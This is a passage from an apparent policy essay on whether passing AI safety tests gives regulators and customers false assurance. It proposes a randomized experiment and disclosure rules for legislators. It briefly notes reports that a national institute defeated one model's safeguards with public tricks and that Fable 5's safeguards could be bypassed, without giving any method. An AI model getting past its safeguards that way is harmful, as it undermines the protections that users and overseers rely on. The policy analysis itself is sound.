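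### How people read AI tests

Nobody knows *r* for AI tests. Stanovsky and colleagues warn that regulation based on benchmarks "risks conferring false assurance". Their experiment measured how models respond to reworded requests. The results support the claim that a pass is poor evidence of safety, but they don't show how many people believe the pass or change what they do because of it.

Some influential people expect a great deal from tests. Kevin Hassett's idea of releasing models only once they had been "proven safe" assumes that somebody can prove it, and OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on GPT-4o having passed its safety tests. But Hassett was describing a plan and OpenAI was answering a lawsuit, and neither case involves an official or a customer who dropped a check because a model had passed a test.

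Test results have also alarmed people. After the British institute found that it could defeat most of one model's safeguards with publicly available tricks, Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* used the finding to argue for tougher safety standards. Reports that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed prompted the export-control directive of June 2026. Pesce (2026), in *Why Evals are Hard*, wrote that the boundaries regulators drew after such episodes "rest on measurements that nobody fully trusts". If he is right, few people are getting much assurance from the tests. But he offers this as an opinion and did not survey anyone.

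Researchers could measure *r* directly, at least for customers. They could show 200 purchasing teams the same AI product and tell half of them, chosen at random, that the model had passed the required tests. If 80 of the 100 uninformed teams ordered their own security review and only 60 of the informed ones did, a quarter of the reviews would have disappeared. If losing a review reduced protection as much as losing any other safeguard, that would be the break-even point in the main example. Varying the wording would show whether a plain warning about what the tests left out leads more teams to order reviews.

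Legislators can reduce the risk without waiting for that experiment. They can require anyone who publicly claims that a model passed to list which dangers the developer did and did not test for. The hospital would then have known that nobody had examined the handling of patient records. Legislators can also stop companies from describing a government review as approval. And they can focus the required tests on dangers that customers and outside researchers are badly placed to find, such as what a model does inside the developer's own network before release. A hospital could never check for those dangers itself, so a passing result would not lead it to relax its checks for them.
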